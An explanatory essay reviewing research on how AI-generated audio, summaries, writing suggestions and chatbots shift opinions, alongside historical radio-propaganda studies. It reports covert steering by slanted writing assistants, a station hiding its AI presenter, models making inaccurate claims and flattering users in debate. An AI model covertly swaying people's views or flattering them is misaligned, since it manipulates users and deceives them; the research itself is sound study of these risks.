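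The closest thing to such a test is "Thy", the undisclosed AI presenter on the Sydney station CADA. According to The Independent's *Australian radio station secretly used an AI host for six months*, the first clue came when the writer Stephanie Coombes asked why Thy had no surname or biography. Audio analysis then found that she pronounced "old school" identically in different shows. RadioInfo Australia's *CADA tops DAB+ listening in Sydney* (2025) reports that the last ratings period before the news broke was the station's second best in the city, with 14,000 more listeners. Those ratings can't show how many listeners had guessed that Thy was AI and didn't mind.

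### What listeners say about AI presenters

Most people object to AI presenters when researchers ask them directly. In early 2026, Edison Research asked weekly podcast consumers how they would feel if their favourite host started using an AI-generated version to present the show. TALKERS's *Edison* (2026) reports that 66% reacted negatively. About a third said they would feel "deceived" and about a third "upset", while 32% chose "skeptical" and 28% "betrayed". Only 14% would be "impressed".

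This question is about losing someone the listener already likes. She may mind a new synthetic narrator less, because it replaces nobody she knows. Podnews reports a broader result from Sounds Profitable's November 2026 survey, in which 51% of American adults found AI-generated podcast hosts unacceptable and 22% found them acceptable. Acceptance was 29% among monthly podcast consumers and 11% among people who had never consumed one. The people most likely to hear an AI host are therefore more accepting of one than the public as a whole.

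The survey also asked people about the last time they came across AI-generated content. Of those who had encountered any, 35% were surprised by it. Among people who were surprised or unsure whether they had expected it, 48% felt annoyed or tricked and 24% were unbothered.

A listener could feel tricked by a station that hid its AI presenter and still believe the traffic report. A synthetic voice doesn't necessarily put people off before they find out what it is. Lavan and colleagues had listeners rate how trustworthy each voice sounded before revealing that some were synthetic, and generic AI voices averaged 57.9 out of 100, compared with 53.8 for human voices. The AI voices also sounded more dominant, at 58 against 40. These ratings concern only the sound of a single sentence, but they contrast with Barnstone's results, in which people clearly preferred human voices to those from an older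 Amazon system.

### What an AI label does to a message

The best evidence on whether people discount AI messages comes from experiments with text. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. It argued for one of four policies that few people had strong views about, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some were told that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

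The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no reliable difference. Support with the AI label was 0.11 points higher than with no label and 1.04 points lower than with the human label. Given the margin of error, the AI label could have reduced support by at most about 1.7 points compared with no label, less than a fifth of the messages' effect. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% accepted that an AI was the author, so disbelief does not explain the lack of a reliable difference.

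Many people may have suspected an AI anyway. Without a label, 31% thought an AI had written the message, 39% thought a person had, and the rest were unsure. Unlike participants overall, older participants were about three points less persuaded by a message labeled as AI-written than by the same message labeled as human-written.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, tested a random sample of 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. Participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated the report, next to an "AI" icon.

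| Outcome | Scale | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy of the article | 5 points | −0.163 |
| Interest in learning more about the policy | 4 points | −0.096 |
| Support for the policy | 5 points | −0.022 (could be chance) |
| Concern about online misinformation | 5 points | −0.014 (could be chance) |

The label lowered perceived accuracy by about 4% of the scale's length and left support almost unchanged. A person may doubt the figures in an article about basic income and still support the policy because of her values. But Wang and colleagues didn't ask about support before people read the article, and they had no comparison group that read nothing, so the article may not have persuaded anyone in the first place. Gallegos and colleagues' experiment is a better test of whether labels reduce persuasion because their messages were clearly persuasive.

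Unlike Wang and colleagues, Gallegos and colleagues found that the AI label had no reliable effect on how accurate people thought the message was. Their label described the AI as an "expert", which may have reassured readers. Wang and colleagues' label named ChatGPT, which only 58% of the British public had heard of at the time.

Unfamiliarity with AI seems to have contributed to the label's effect. Wang and colleagues gave half of their participants a short introduction to generative AI before the article. Based on the published figures, the label appears to have lowered perceived accuracy by roughly 0.24 points among people who had not read the introduction and 0.08 among those who had. More people use AI now than in 2024, so the effect may have shrunk.

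Other experiments have found a larger penalty, depending on what the researchers asked. The review *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. In another, people thought an AI adviser less competent but rated its advice just as highly and were equally willing to use it. People can call an argument unpersuasive even if it has changed their minds. The Edison survey has a similar limitation, because respondents were predicting their own reactions.

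Voice could make an AI label matter more than it does in text. Part of a podcast's appeal is hearing a person talk about her own life, and a label can spoil that appeal in a way it can't spoil a list of policy arguments. Gallegos and colleagues expect a larger penalty from labels if AI messages become more personal.

### How doubt about a source wears off

A listener who discounts a message may later stop discounting it. Suppose she hears a good argument for charging drivers to enter the city centre, then learns that the company selling the enforcement cameras paid for the programme. At first she dismisses the argument. A month later she remembers it but has forgotten the company's involvement, and she favours the charge more than she did on the day she heard the programme. Psychologists call this delayed rise in influence the sleeper effect. The news about the company is a discounting cue,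 which is information that gives people a reason to reject a message.

In 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss proposed that people remember both the message and its source but stop connecting them. A later explanation treats the message and the cue as separate influences that push in opposite directions and fade at different speeds. If $M$ is the initial effect of the message, $D$ the initial effect of the doubt, and $h_M$ and $h_D$ the times each takes to lose half its strength, then after time $t$

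$$\text{change in opinion} = M \cdot 2^{-t/h_M} - D \cdot 2^{-t/h_D}$$

Suppose that a message moves opinion by 10 points, about as much as Gallegos and colleagues' messages did. In this invented example, the message's effect halves every six weeks and the doubt halves every two. The table compares a strong doubt, which at first reduces the message's effect by 8 points, with one that reduces it by 1.7 points, the largest reduction from an AI label that Gallegos and colleagues' results allow.

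| Weeks later | No doubt | Strong doubt | Largest likely effect of an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Only the strong doubt produces a sleeper effect, in which opinion moves further towards the message between the first day and the third week. A message with the AI label has most of its influence from the beginning, so forgetting the label restores little.

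*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) pooled the available experiments. People who had received a discounting cue (a reason to doubt the message) became more persuaded over time when both the arguments and the cue had made a strong initial impression. The increase was greater when the cue came after the message, and among people with more ability or motivation to think about the message.

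The sleeper effect is hard to produce even in a laboratory. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues ran 16 experiments and a replication, published in 1988, to find out when it occurs. They produced it reliably when people noted the important arguments, received the discounting cue after the message, and then immediately rated the communicator's trustworthiness. Someone with a podcast on in the kitchen does not note the arguments or rate the host, and may have little opportunity to think about what is said. A strong sleeper effect is therefore unlikely in background listening. It is more likely when someone has followed an entire episode closely and afterwards reads that the host was synthetic.

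The timing of the cue matters because people who know about a source in advance can take it into account as they listen. According to *The continued influence effect and situation models*, a 2026 study of how people respond to corrections, learning early that a source is unreliable should shape how people understand the events. If they learn it late, they store that information separately in memory, and its link to what they have already understood soon weakens. The researchers used a 45-minute delay, expecting the immediate effect of a late disclosure to disappear by then.

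The effect of warnings about the content itself can also fade. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a 2021 study of fake-news warnings, reports that they helped only briefly. It also notes that someone who has seen a story with a warning may later get it from a friend without one. The cook is in this position when her colleague repeats the claim about the Tour de France without a label.

### A label at the start of an episode

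An announcement such as "this programme uses AI-generated voices" at the start of an episode should make a sleeper effect less likely, because it comes before the message. But it only works on people who hear it. A driver who turns on the radio ten minutes into a show misses it, and someone filling a pan when the next episode starts may hear it no better than the advertisements around it. If the label comes at the end, a bedtime listener is probably already asleep, and anyone still awake hears it after the message.

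Written labels have an advantage over spoken ones. Participants in Wang and colleagues' study saw the label just before they rated the article. A spoken label lasts only a few seconds, and if the voice sounds human, nothing in the following hour reminds the listener of the label.

A listener must also remember which programme the label belonged to. Someone who plays several history shows a week, some made by people and some by AI, may remember hearing an AI narrator but not whether the line about the Tour de France came from that show. The fading that Henderson and colleagues measured does not show that forgetting the source is harmless, because their study gave participants no reason for doubt that they could later forget.

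A rough calculation shows how little of a label's effect might survive. Suppose that 70% of an episode's listeners are there for the opening, half of those take in the label, and half of those still connect it with the claim three weeks later. That leaves 17.5% of the audience. If each of them marks the claim down by 0.163 points, as Wang and colleagues' readers did with the article, the average reduction is

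$$0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.163 \approx 0.03$$

points on a five-point scale, or less than 1% of its length. In Henderson and colleagues' experiment, a single earlier exposure still raised a claim's rated truth by between 2% and 5% of the scale's length after a week to a month. The three shares are guesses, but even if every listener heard and remembered the label, it would only roughly cancel the effect of having heard the claim once before.

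## Experiments on AI text and speech that shift opinions

In experiments, slanted AI text has shifted the opinions of people who were looking up a topic such as raw milk or writing an essay, and who hadn't asked to be persuaded. The shifts were usually modest, and most of the essay writers thought the AI text was balanced. Conversations with AI systems can have larger effects, but they require the person to reply. None of these experiments distracted participants, so they are better evidence about influence people didn't ask for than about influence they weren't paying attention to.

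### Summaries above search results

Search engines such as Google and Bing now often show an AI-written summary with their results. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested whether a slanted summary affects what people think of a disputed health topic. They showed 2,004 Americans a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed twelve results in random order, including four that described benefits, four that described harms and four that were neutral.

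About 1,600 of the participants also saw a 100-word "AI Overview" at the top or in the middle of the page. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written it from the same results after being told to cover only the benefits or only the harms. Another 396 people saw only the results. Everyone then rated the product or practice on six-point scales, where higher numbers were more favourable.

| Summary | Attitude | Intention to use it |
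|---|---|---|
| Benefits, at the top | 3.89 | 3.65 |
| Benefits, in the middle | 3.74 | 3.53 |
| None | 3.43 | 3.45 |
| Harms, in the middle | 3.17 | 3.19 |
| Harms, at the top | 2.92 | 3.01 |

Summaries of benefits improved attitudes by 0.25 standard deviations, and summaries of harms worsened them by 0.27. Harm summaries also reduced people's intention to use the product and shifted their views on regulating it, each by a little over 0.2 standard deviations. Benefit summaries had no reliable effect on either. Xu and colleagues count the effects on all three outcomes as confirmed because they tested both kinds of summary jointly, and the harm summaries were enough to make the joint result significant. These results don't establish that harm summaries persuade better, since the difference between the two kinds could be due to chance.

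Moving a harm summary from the middle to the top of the page lowered attitudes by a further quarter of a point. Moving a benefit summary raised them by less, and that increase could be due to chance. Position had no reliable effect on intentions or policy views.

The summaries contained only information from the results on the same page. Xu and colleagues suggest that people relied on the summary instead of weighing the twelve results. Repetition could also have contributed, since anyone who read both the summary and the results saw the same claims twice. A control page that showed the four favourable results twice, without a summary, would help separate the two explanations.

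Benefit summaries had more influence on people who were less familiar with the topic. Each extra point on a six-point familiarity scale reduced the effect on attitudes by 0.19 points, about half of the average effect. Each extra point of trust in AI increased the effect by 0.25 points. Neither familiarity nor trust reliably changed the effect of harm summaries on attitudes. People rated their familiarity and trust after seeing the page, so the summary may have influenced those ratings.

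Xu and colleagues describe the exposure as "passive", meaning that participants couldn't click on anything. The participants weren't distracted, and they spent about a minute and a half on the page. Of the 1,608 who were shown a summary, 1,214 said they had noticed and read it. If the summary didn't affect the other quarter, the readers' attitudes moved by about half a point instead of 0.4.

But some people may have read the summary without realising what it was. About a fifth of participants answered incorrectly when asked whether the page had contained an AI summary, and one later wrote in to say they had been concentrating on other things. Excluding these people made the effect on attitudes very slightly stronger. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether a summary influences people who only glance at it.

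### The first source people see

A second study of how much placement matters used product reviews. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 Americans to imagine buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and rubbish bags for a friend. For each product, participants saw the Amazon description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or some of the reviews themselves, then the other. After each step they said how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it.

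The researchers made some summaries positive and others negative by changing a few words, such as describing a camera's autofocus as "slow" instead of "fast". People's opinions moved in the direction of the summary, and negative summaries moved them more. The order in which people read the summary and the reviews mattered most. A summary had more influence when people saw it before the reviews, whereas the reviews had about the same influence either way. When the two conflicted, people sided more with the reviews.

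Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summary, even when the summary had influenced them more. Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much they rely on AI summaries. This is plausible, but helpfulness differs from influence. A shopper might know that a summary discouraged her from buying a camera and still think she learned more from the reviews.

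The repeated questions may also have strengthened first impressions, because people who have just given a camera a low rating may want to seem consistent. But the repeated questions can't explain why reviews overturned an earlier impression when summaries didn't. Real shoppers or searchers also might not go on to a second source. Wang and colleagues cite research in which people who saw an AI summary were less likely to click on the links below it, so the summary may give them their only impression.

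### Suggestions that appear while people write

A writing assistant can influence people who asked only for help with their wording. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided, and the rest had an assistant that suggested how to continue. Hidden instructions made its suggestions favour one side. If a writer began arguing the opposite, another hidden instruction steered the next suggestion back to the favoured side.

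People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that it is good for society, and people whose assistant criticised it were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. They still wrote most of their sentences themselves, accepting no suggestions in 63% of them on average and taking only 11.5% entirely from the assistant.

A survey later in the same session suggests that some people also changed their minds. Of those who wrote with the favourable assistant, 45% said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. The two assistants shifted opinion in their respective directions by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations.

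Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for opinions beforehand, because participants might have felt bound by their answers. Instead, they asked at the end what participants had thought before the task, and the assistant had shifted those answers too, by 0.14 standard deviations. Some people apparently remembered their new opinion as the one they had always held, which would make it very hard for them to notice a change.

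Most people didn't notice the slant either. Only 10% of those whose assistant took their side said its suggestions weren't balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those whose assistant took the other side. About a fifth of the second group thought the assistant had influenced their argument.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this with two experiments on 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Suggestions that favoured testing moved their opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, compared with people who wrote unaided. Opinions moved even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. People who reject arguments for testing are probably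 more opposed to it than average, so this comparison is more likely to understate the effect than to exaggerate it.

Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions moved less. A podcast listener is more like these readers than like the people who wrote with the assistant. Williams-Ceci mentions three possible explanations for the effect of writing. Two apply only to people who have written something, who may adjust their opinions to match what they just argued or infer their opinions from it. The third is that one-sided arguments stay foremost in a person's mind, which could also happen to a listener.

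The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task, so it didn't have to rely on their memory. They then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who had a slanted assistant moved towards its side, while the control group's opinions didn't move.

Participants who were warned about the bias, either before or straight after writing, shifted their opinions as much as those who had no warning. General warnings also did little in Fang and colleagues' experiment with background music and banner ads, and labels saying that AI wrote a message barely reduce its influence. Williams-Ceci suggests that a warning might work better if it appeared next to each biased suggestion.

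### One-way messages and conversations

Most recent research on AI persuasion uses chatbots that respond to what a person says, whereas a podcast is a one-way message. If much of a chatbot's influence comes from the exchange, that research overstates how persuasive a podcast could be. Two large studies published in 2025 had conflicting results on how much the exchange matters.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared the effects of talking with an AI and only reading a 200-word message. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o (a difference of 2.94 points on a scale from 0 to 100) and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5 (3.60 points). These figures imply that the messages moved people by about 7 points and the conversations by 10 or a little more.

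In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found no such advantage. They had GPT-4 argue against participants' existing views in two experiments, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and one with 1,819 on political topics in schools. Some participants read a single message, either generic or tailored to them. Others had a conversation in which the AI either argued directly or tried to draw out their own reasons for changing their minds. Both types of message and the direct conversation had similar effects, and drawing out people's own reasons was often the least effective approach.

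| | Hackenburg and colleagues | Argyle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Conversation** | 2 to 10 turns, as people chose; on average 7 turns and 9 minutes | Exactly 6 turns, lasting a few minutes at most |
| **Topics** | A wide range of British political issues | Two divisive American issues |
| **Effect of a message** | About 7 points | About 2.5 to 4 points |
| **Effect of a direct conversation** | 10 points or slightly more | About 2.5 to 4 points |

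The results may conflict less than they seem to. The messages in Argyle and colleagues' experiments had such small effects that the 41% to 52% advantage Hackenburg and colleagues found for conversation would have amounted to only one or two points. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences of more than about 1.5 points, so they could have missed an advantage towards the lower end of that range.

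Length is another likely reason, since a nine-minute conversation leaves time for more arguments than a 200-word message. Argyle and colleagues removed most of that advantage by keeping their conversations short and checking that the main arguments were much the same in every condition. They wanted to isolate the effect of elaboration, and found no sign that exchanging messages makes people easier to persuade by increasing elaboration. They acknowledge that longer or repeated conversations might produce different results.

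Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with facts and evidence. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. These claims probably don't explain the whole advantage of conversation over a written message, though. The average conversation in their experiments contained 5.6 of them, which at 0.3 points each would add 1.7 points over a message that contained none. Answering a person's particular objections may explain some of the rest.

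Models' claims were less accurate when they made more of them. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. Telling another model to invent its evidence made it no more persuasive, which suggests that falsehood wasn't what persuaded people.

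A podcast script can hold far more claims than a 200-word message, which takes little more than a minute to read aloud. It can't adapt to each listener, but this may make it only slightly less persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments and had no clear benefit in Argyle and colleagues'. Chen and colleagues' three-minute videos, which were also one-way, persuaded people about as much as AI chats did. Being unable to reply to listeners therefore seems to weaken a podcast less than listeners missing half of its claims would.

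### Talking with an AI aloud

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, tested spoken conversation. Of 616 people in Britain, about three-quarters talked with GPT-4o, which they could interrupt, for ten minutes on average about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The researchers told the model to hold one view, to hold the opposite view, or just to discuss the topic. They never told it to persuade anyone. The remaining participants recorded a short statement of their own views, to control for the effect of thinking aloud.

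The opinion scale ran from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far). Compared with people who only recorded a statement, those who heard the model argue "not far enough" moved 0.96 points towards that view, and those who heard it argue the opposite moved 0.38 points towards "too far". The first shift is nearly a tenth of the scale, about as large as the effect of the typed conversations in which Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to persuade.

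People also moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough" when the model had no instruction to take a side. Frantzi and colleagues attribute this to a leaning in the model. The model also argued "not far enough" more capably than "too far". It introduced new evidence in 98% of those conversations, compared with 88% for "too far", and answered 83% of opponents' reasons, compared with only a quarter. The researchers point out that good arguments for "too far" may also be scarcer. Testing only one topic can't distinguish this explanation from a leaning in the model.

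Other models might also shift opinions without being instructed to, because their ordinary answers contain a lot of argument. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (*Spontaneous Persuasion*, 2026) simulated everyday conversations with five models and found at least one persuasive technique in all but three of 7,657 replies, compared with 63% of popular human replies to similar questions on Reddit. Their definition is broad, since giving a logical reason counts as a technique. The simulated users also had no opinions to change.

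Participants in the spoken experiment weren't good judges of what had influenced them. In about nine out of ten conversations, the model flattered people or avoided really challenging them. People found these conversations more persuasive than the rest, but their opinions changed by about the same amount. Because there were so few other conversations to compare, the margin of error on this difference is about half a point either way, so this behavior could still have had an effect as large as some of the shifts above. On average, people rated the model as similarly persuasive whichever side it took, although one side moved them more than twice as far as the other.

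The experiment had no typed version, so it can't show whether a voice makes arguments more or less persuasive. An AI-made podcast would also use a synthetic voice, but its listeners wouldn't have to reply.

### How much attention people paid

| Experiment | What people had to do | When researchers last measured opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Search summaries (Xu and colleagues) | Browse one page | Same session |
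| Product summaries (Wang and colleagues) | Answer two questions after each new piece of information | Same session |
| Slanted assistant (Jakesch and colleagues) | Write five sentences | Same session |
| Slanted assistant (Williams-Ceci and colleagues) | Write a short essay | Soon after writing |
| Messages and chats (Argyle and colleagues) | Read a message or reply six times | Straight afterwards |
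| Messages and chats (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Read a message or chat for about nine minutes | A month later, for some conversations |
| Spoken dialogue (Frantzi and colleagues) | Talk for about ten minutes | Straight afterwards |

None of these experiments tested the effect of inattention by comparing people who had a distracting task with people who didn't. None used an AI-made podcast or news bulletin either. The search experiment comes closest to testing inattention, since people could skip the summary without penalty and some did. The writing experiments resemble background listening only in that participants were unaware of the influence. They missed the slant even though they were thinking about the topic the whole time.

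Jakesch and colleagues found that the assistant shifted the posts of faster writers more. On a scale from −1 to 1, the shift was 0.38 for people who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 for those who took four to six minutes. Hurried writers may have questioned the suggestions less. They may also have accepted them just to finish sooner, without changing their minds. Because participants chose their own pace, the faster writers could also have differed from the slower ones in other ways.

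Only Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions much later. After a month, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. If the effect faded at a steady rate, it halved about every three weeks. According to the elaboration likelihood model, opinions last longer when people have worked through the arguments, so a podcast's effect on someone half-listening might fade faster.

Distraction would probably weaken a podcast's effect more than a search summary's. A summary fits its whole case into 100 words under clear subheadings, so a reader can tell at a glance which side it takes. When a podcast relies on dozens of facts over half an hour, a distracted listener misses some of them. The closest audio equivalents to a search summary are a voice assistant's short answer and the headlines at the start of a news bulletin, which are brief enough for a busy person to hear in full.

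## What radio history and arithmetic say about effects on whole populations

In Croatian villages that could pick up Serbian public radio, extreme nationalist parties won about two percentage points more of the vote in 2007 than in otherwise similar villages. Radio studies like this one are closer to background listening than laboratory experiments are, because people heard the broadcasts in daily life, often with the radio on all day. Their responses depended on what they already thought, and some moved away from the broadcaster's view. AI-made audio would probably need a similarly large audience to have effects on this scale, and most of it has almost no listeners.

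### Hills as a coin toss

People choose their radio stations, so a survey showing that a nationalist station has nationalist listeners can't establish that the station made them nationalists. An ideal experiment would choose at random which villages receive the broadcast. Economists look for places where hills and other terrain blocked the signal from some villages roughly at random.

Suppose two villages are both 30 kilometres from a radio transmitter, but one has a clear view of the mast and the other lies behind a ridge. The ridge has nothing to do with politics, so if the villages vote differently, the radio is a likely reason. Researchers can extend this comparison to hundreds of villages by calculating each one's signal strength from the position and power of the transmitters and the shape of the land. They check whether villages with a stronger signal voted differently, after allowing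 for distance from the border, age, education and other factors they can measure.

Two further checks make the comparison more convincing. Researchers can calculate how strong the signal would have been over flat ground and control for it, which leaves only the differences caused by hills. They can also run the same comparison for a station that shouldn't have any political effect. If villages with good reception of that station also vote more for nationalists, something else about villages with good reception is probably responsible.

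Podcasts reach any phone with a connection, so researchers can't compare villages that receive them with villages where hills block the signal, as they can with radio. *Blameocracy* (Bilotta, Binetti and Manferdini, 2026) instead used the early history of Twitter, which spread unevenly across the US after the South by Southwest festival in 2007. The paper used the resulting differences between counties to study tweets in which members of Congress blamed someone for a bad outcome. When the share of blaming tweets rose by one standard deviation, small donations to a politician from a county with average Twitter use rose by about 2.6%. Nobody seems to have found similar accidental differences in exposure to AI-made audio.

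### Serbian radio in Croatia

*Cross-Border Media and Nationalism* (DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2014) comes closest to studying incidental listening. Croats and Serbs fought a war in eastern Croatia from 1991 to 1995. More than a decade later, Serbia's public stations still had an official mission to strengthen Serbian national identity, and their signal crossed the border into Croatia. Serbian and Croatian differ about as much as British and American English.

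Most people in the region left the radio on all day. In a working-paper version, DellaVigna and colleagues suggest that Croats tuned in to Serbian stations largely for the music, including singers from socialist Yugoslavia whom Croatia had banned, and heard political content as they listened. About 9% of the stations' coverage concerned neighbouring countries, and this coverage focused on war and war crimes.

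DellaVigna and colleagues took a portable radio to 139 Croatian villages, tried to pick up a Serbian public station from the centre of each, and succeeded in 16. In the 2012 version of their paper, they report that extreme nationalist parties' vote share was 2.3 percentage points higher in the villages with reception, compared with a regional average of about 7%. Those villages were also 35 to 40 percentage points more likely to have offensive anti-Serb graffiti. Hungarian radio, which few Croats understand, made no difference to the vote.

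Croats who heard Serbian nationalism on the radio apparently responded with Croatian nationalism. A slanted programme can therefore influence listeners without persuading them, especially if it attacks a group they belong to. In a related experiment, 80 Croatian students listened to a 15-minute mix of news and songs. Those whose mix included Serbian public radio were more hostile to Serbs afterwards than those who heard only Croatian radio. On most questions, they were also more hostile than students who heard a Serbian station that was more neutral towards Croats. But the students were sitting in a classroom with nothing else to do, so the experiment doesn't establish that the same mix would provoke people who listen while doing something else, such as washing up.

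The village results have weaknesses too. When the researchers adjusted for the signal each village would have had over flat ground, the difference between villages with and without reception was no longer reliable, although calculated signal strength still had a reliable effect. The pattern held in the 2011 election but not in 2003, at least in the villages they visited. They point out that in 2003 engineers were still repairing the transmitters and many people lived and voted in refugee camps. This explanation is reasonable, but researchers can usually find a reasonable explanation for a result that doesn't fit.

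### Calculating a persuasion rate

A village's vote share understates the effect on listeners, because many people in the village never tune in. Economists correct for this with the persuasion rate, which is the share of people reached by a message who change their behaviour, among those not already convinced. For the Croatian villages, the formula is

$$f = \frac{v_T - v_C}{e_T - e_C} \times \frac{t}{1 - v_C}$$

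where $v_T$ and $v_C$ are the extreme nationalist vote shares in villages with and without Serbian radio, $e_T$ and $e_C$ are the shares of people who listen to it, and $t$ is turnout. With the figures from the 2012 version, the calculation has three steps:

- **Votes.** The nationalist share was 2.26 percentage points higher with Serbian radio. Since 56.2% of eligible people voted, this is about 1.27 extra votes for every 100 of them.
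- **Listeners.** The share of people who listened was 31.3 percentage points higher. Dividing 1.27 by 31.3 gives about 4.1 extra votes per 100 extra listeners.
- **People already convinced.** Without Serbian radio, 5.7% of voters would have chosen these parties anyway. Dividing by the remaining 94.3% gives a persuasion rate of 4.3%.

About one in 23 extra listeners, or 4.3%, therefore changed their vote. A second calculation, based on signal strength, gives 2.7%. Both figures are at the low end of published estimates, most of which are for the audience a broadcaster was trying to reach.

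The listening figures are the weakest part of the calculation. They come from street interviews with 70 people in nine villages, and about half of those approached refused. The persuasion rate would be 6.7% if the true difference in listening were 20 percentage points, and 3.0% if it were 45 points.

The formula also counts anyone who ever listened as reached. In villages with reception, only 32% of interviewees listened to Serbian radio at least once a week, and even they may have missed much of the political content, so the rate among people who took in a political item could be much higher than 4.3%.

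The calculation could also err in the other direction and overstate the rate for listeners, because it attributes every extra vote to someone who listened. If listeners complained to their neighbours about what they had heard, some of those votes came from people who had never tuned in.

### When listeners influence their neighbours

This kind of spread is central to the best-known radio study, on the genocide in Rwanda. In 1994, militias and civilians from the Hutu majority killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. The station Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) broadcast calls for the killing. It had become popular the year before with music, call-in shows and gossip.

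In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), Yanagizawa-Drott compared coverage by a radio station that called for genocide in hilly Rwanda with the number of people prosecuted in each village for taking part, about 509,000 in all. Participation was 12% to 13% higher where coverage was greater by one standard deviation. He attributes about 51,000 participants, a tenth of the total, to the station. Reception of another station, which didn't call for genocide, had no effect.

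He attributes the participation of about 6,000 militia members to radio coverage in their own village and 16,000 to coverage in neighbouring villages. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that the broadcasts had an influence well beyond their audience because they persuaded a limited number of local leaders, who then went to nearby villages and recruited people face to face.

In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, Danning (2018) objects that being able to receive a station isn't the same as listening to it. DellaVigna and colleagues had at least a small survey of listeners, whereas Yanagizawa-Drott had to infer listening from reception. The median village had reception in only a tenth of its area, and only 104 of 1,065 villages had it in at least half. Danning then tested whether reception helped to predict violence in places left out of the model, and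 it didn't. This result makes the estimate of 10% less secure, although a real effect of moderate size could also fail the test, because many other things determined where people killed.

Even if the estimate is right, RTLM is a poor guide to what a false claim in a history podcast might do. The station spoke for the people in power, made clear that the government wouldn't punish killers, and sometimes told listeners where to find particular victims. Someone could act on this information without changing any belief about Tutsis.

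### The same broadcast in different towns

German radio before the Second World War provides an unusual test of whether broadcasts affect votes, because its political slant reversed. In 2015 the economist Maja Adena and colleagues reported that the Nazi vote grew more slowly in areas with radio access while the Weimar government controlled the political news. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the broadcasts favoured the Nazis, and radio access began to help them. If the effect had only reflected how sympathetic areas with good reception already were to the Nazis, it shouldn't have reversed.

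According to Danning's summary of the research, later antisemitic broadcasts led to more denunciations of Jews in places where antisemitism had historically been high and fewer where it had been low. The national average effect could therefore be near zero, even though radio had changed behaviour in both kinds of town. Researchers who measured only the average effect of a slanted AI podcast could miss its effects in the same way.

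Broadcasts can also change behaviour without changing beliefs much. In 2009 the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck reported a year-long field experiment in Rwanda, in which some communities listened to a radio drama about reconciliation and others to one about health. The reconciliation drama changed how people behaved and what they thought others in their community approved of, but it had little effect on their personal beliefs.

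That result fits Weaver and colleagues' finding that hearing an opinion repeatedly makes it seem more widespread. If podcasts change people's idea of what is normal, a survey of only their own beliefs could miss the effect. But Paluck's participants listened to the episodes in groups, so they could see their neighbours' reactions, evidence of what other people think that someone listening alone doesn't get.

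### Whether small effects add up

People who worry about background media often argue that even a tiny effect will grow over years of exposure. How much it grows depends on how much of each effect remains at the next exposure. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) measured this for American partisan news.

In one experiment, 3,367 people watched an MSNBC clip in favour of breaking up big technology companies, a Fox News clip against it, or a cookery clip about a fried chicken sandwich. They then chose which of nine companies the government should break up. MSNBC viewers chose 0.49 more companies than cookery viewers. A week later, among the 54% who came back, the difference was 0.23, or 47% of the original effect. The Fox clip's effect fell from 0.31 companies to 0.11, which could be due to chance.

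An earlier experiment used written articles about legalising marijuana. A Fox article against legalisation still had an effect two weeks later, if anything a larger one, although people had chosen another article to read in between. An MSNBC article in favour had no reliable effect at any point.

Results like these can be turned into a ceiling. Let each exposure move opinion by $s$ points, and let a share $r$ of any movement remain when the next exposure comes. After many exposures, the total approaches

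$$s\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{s}{1-r}$$

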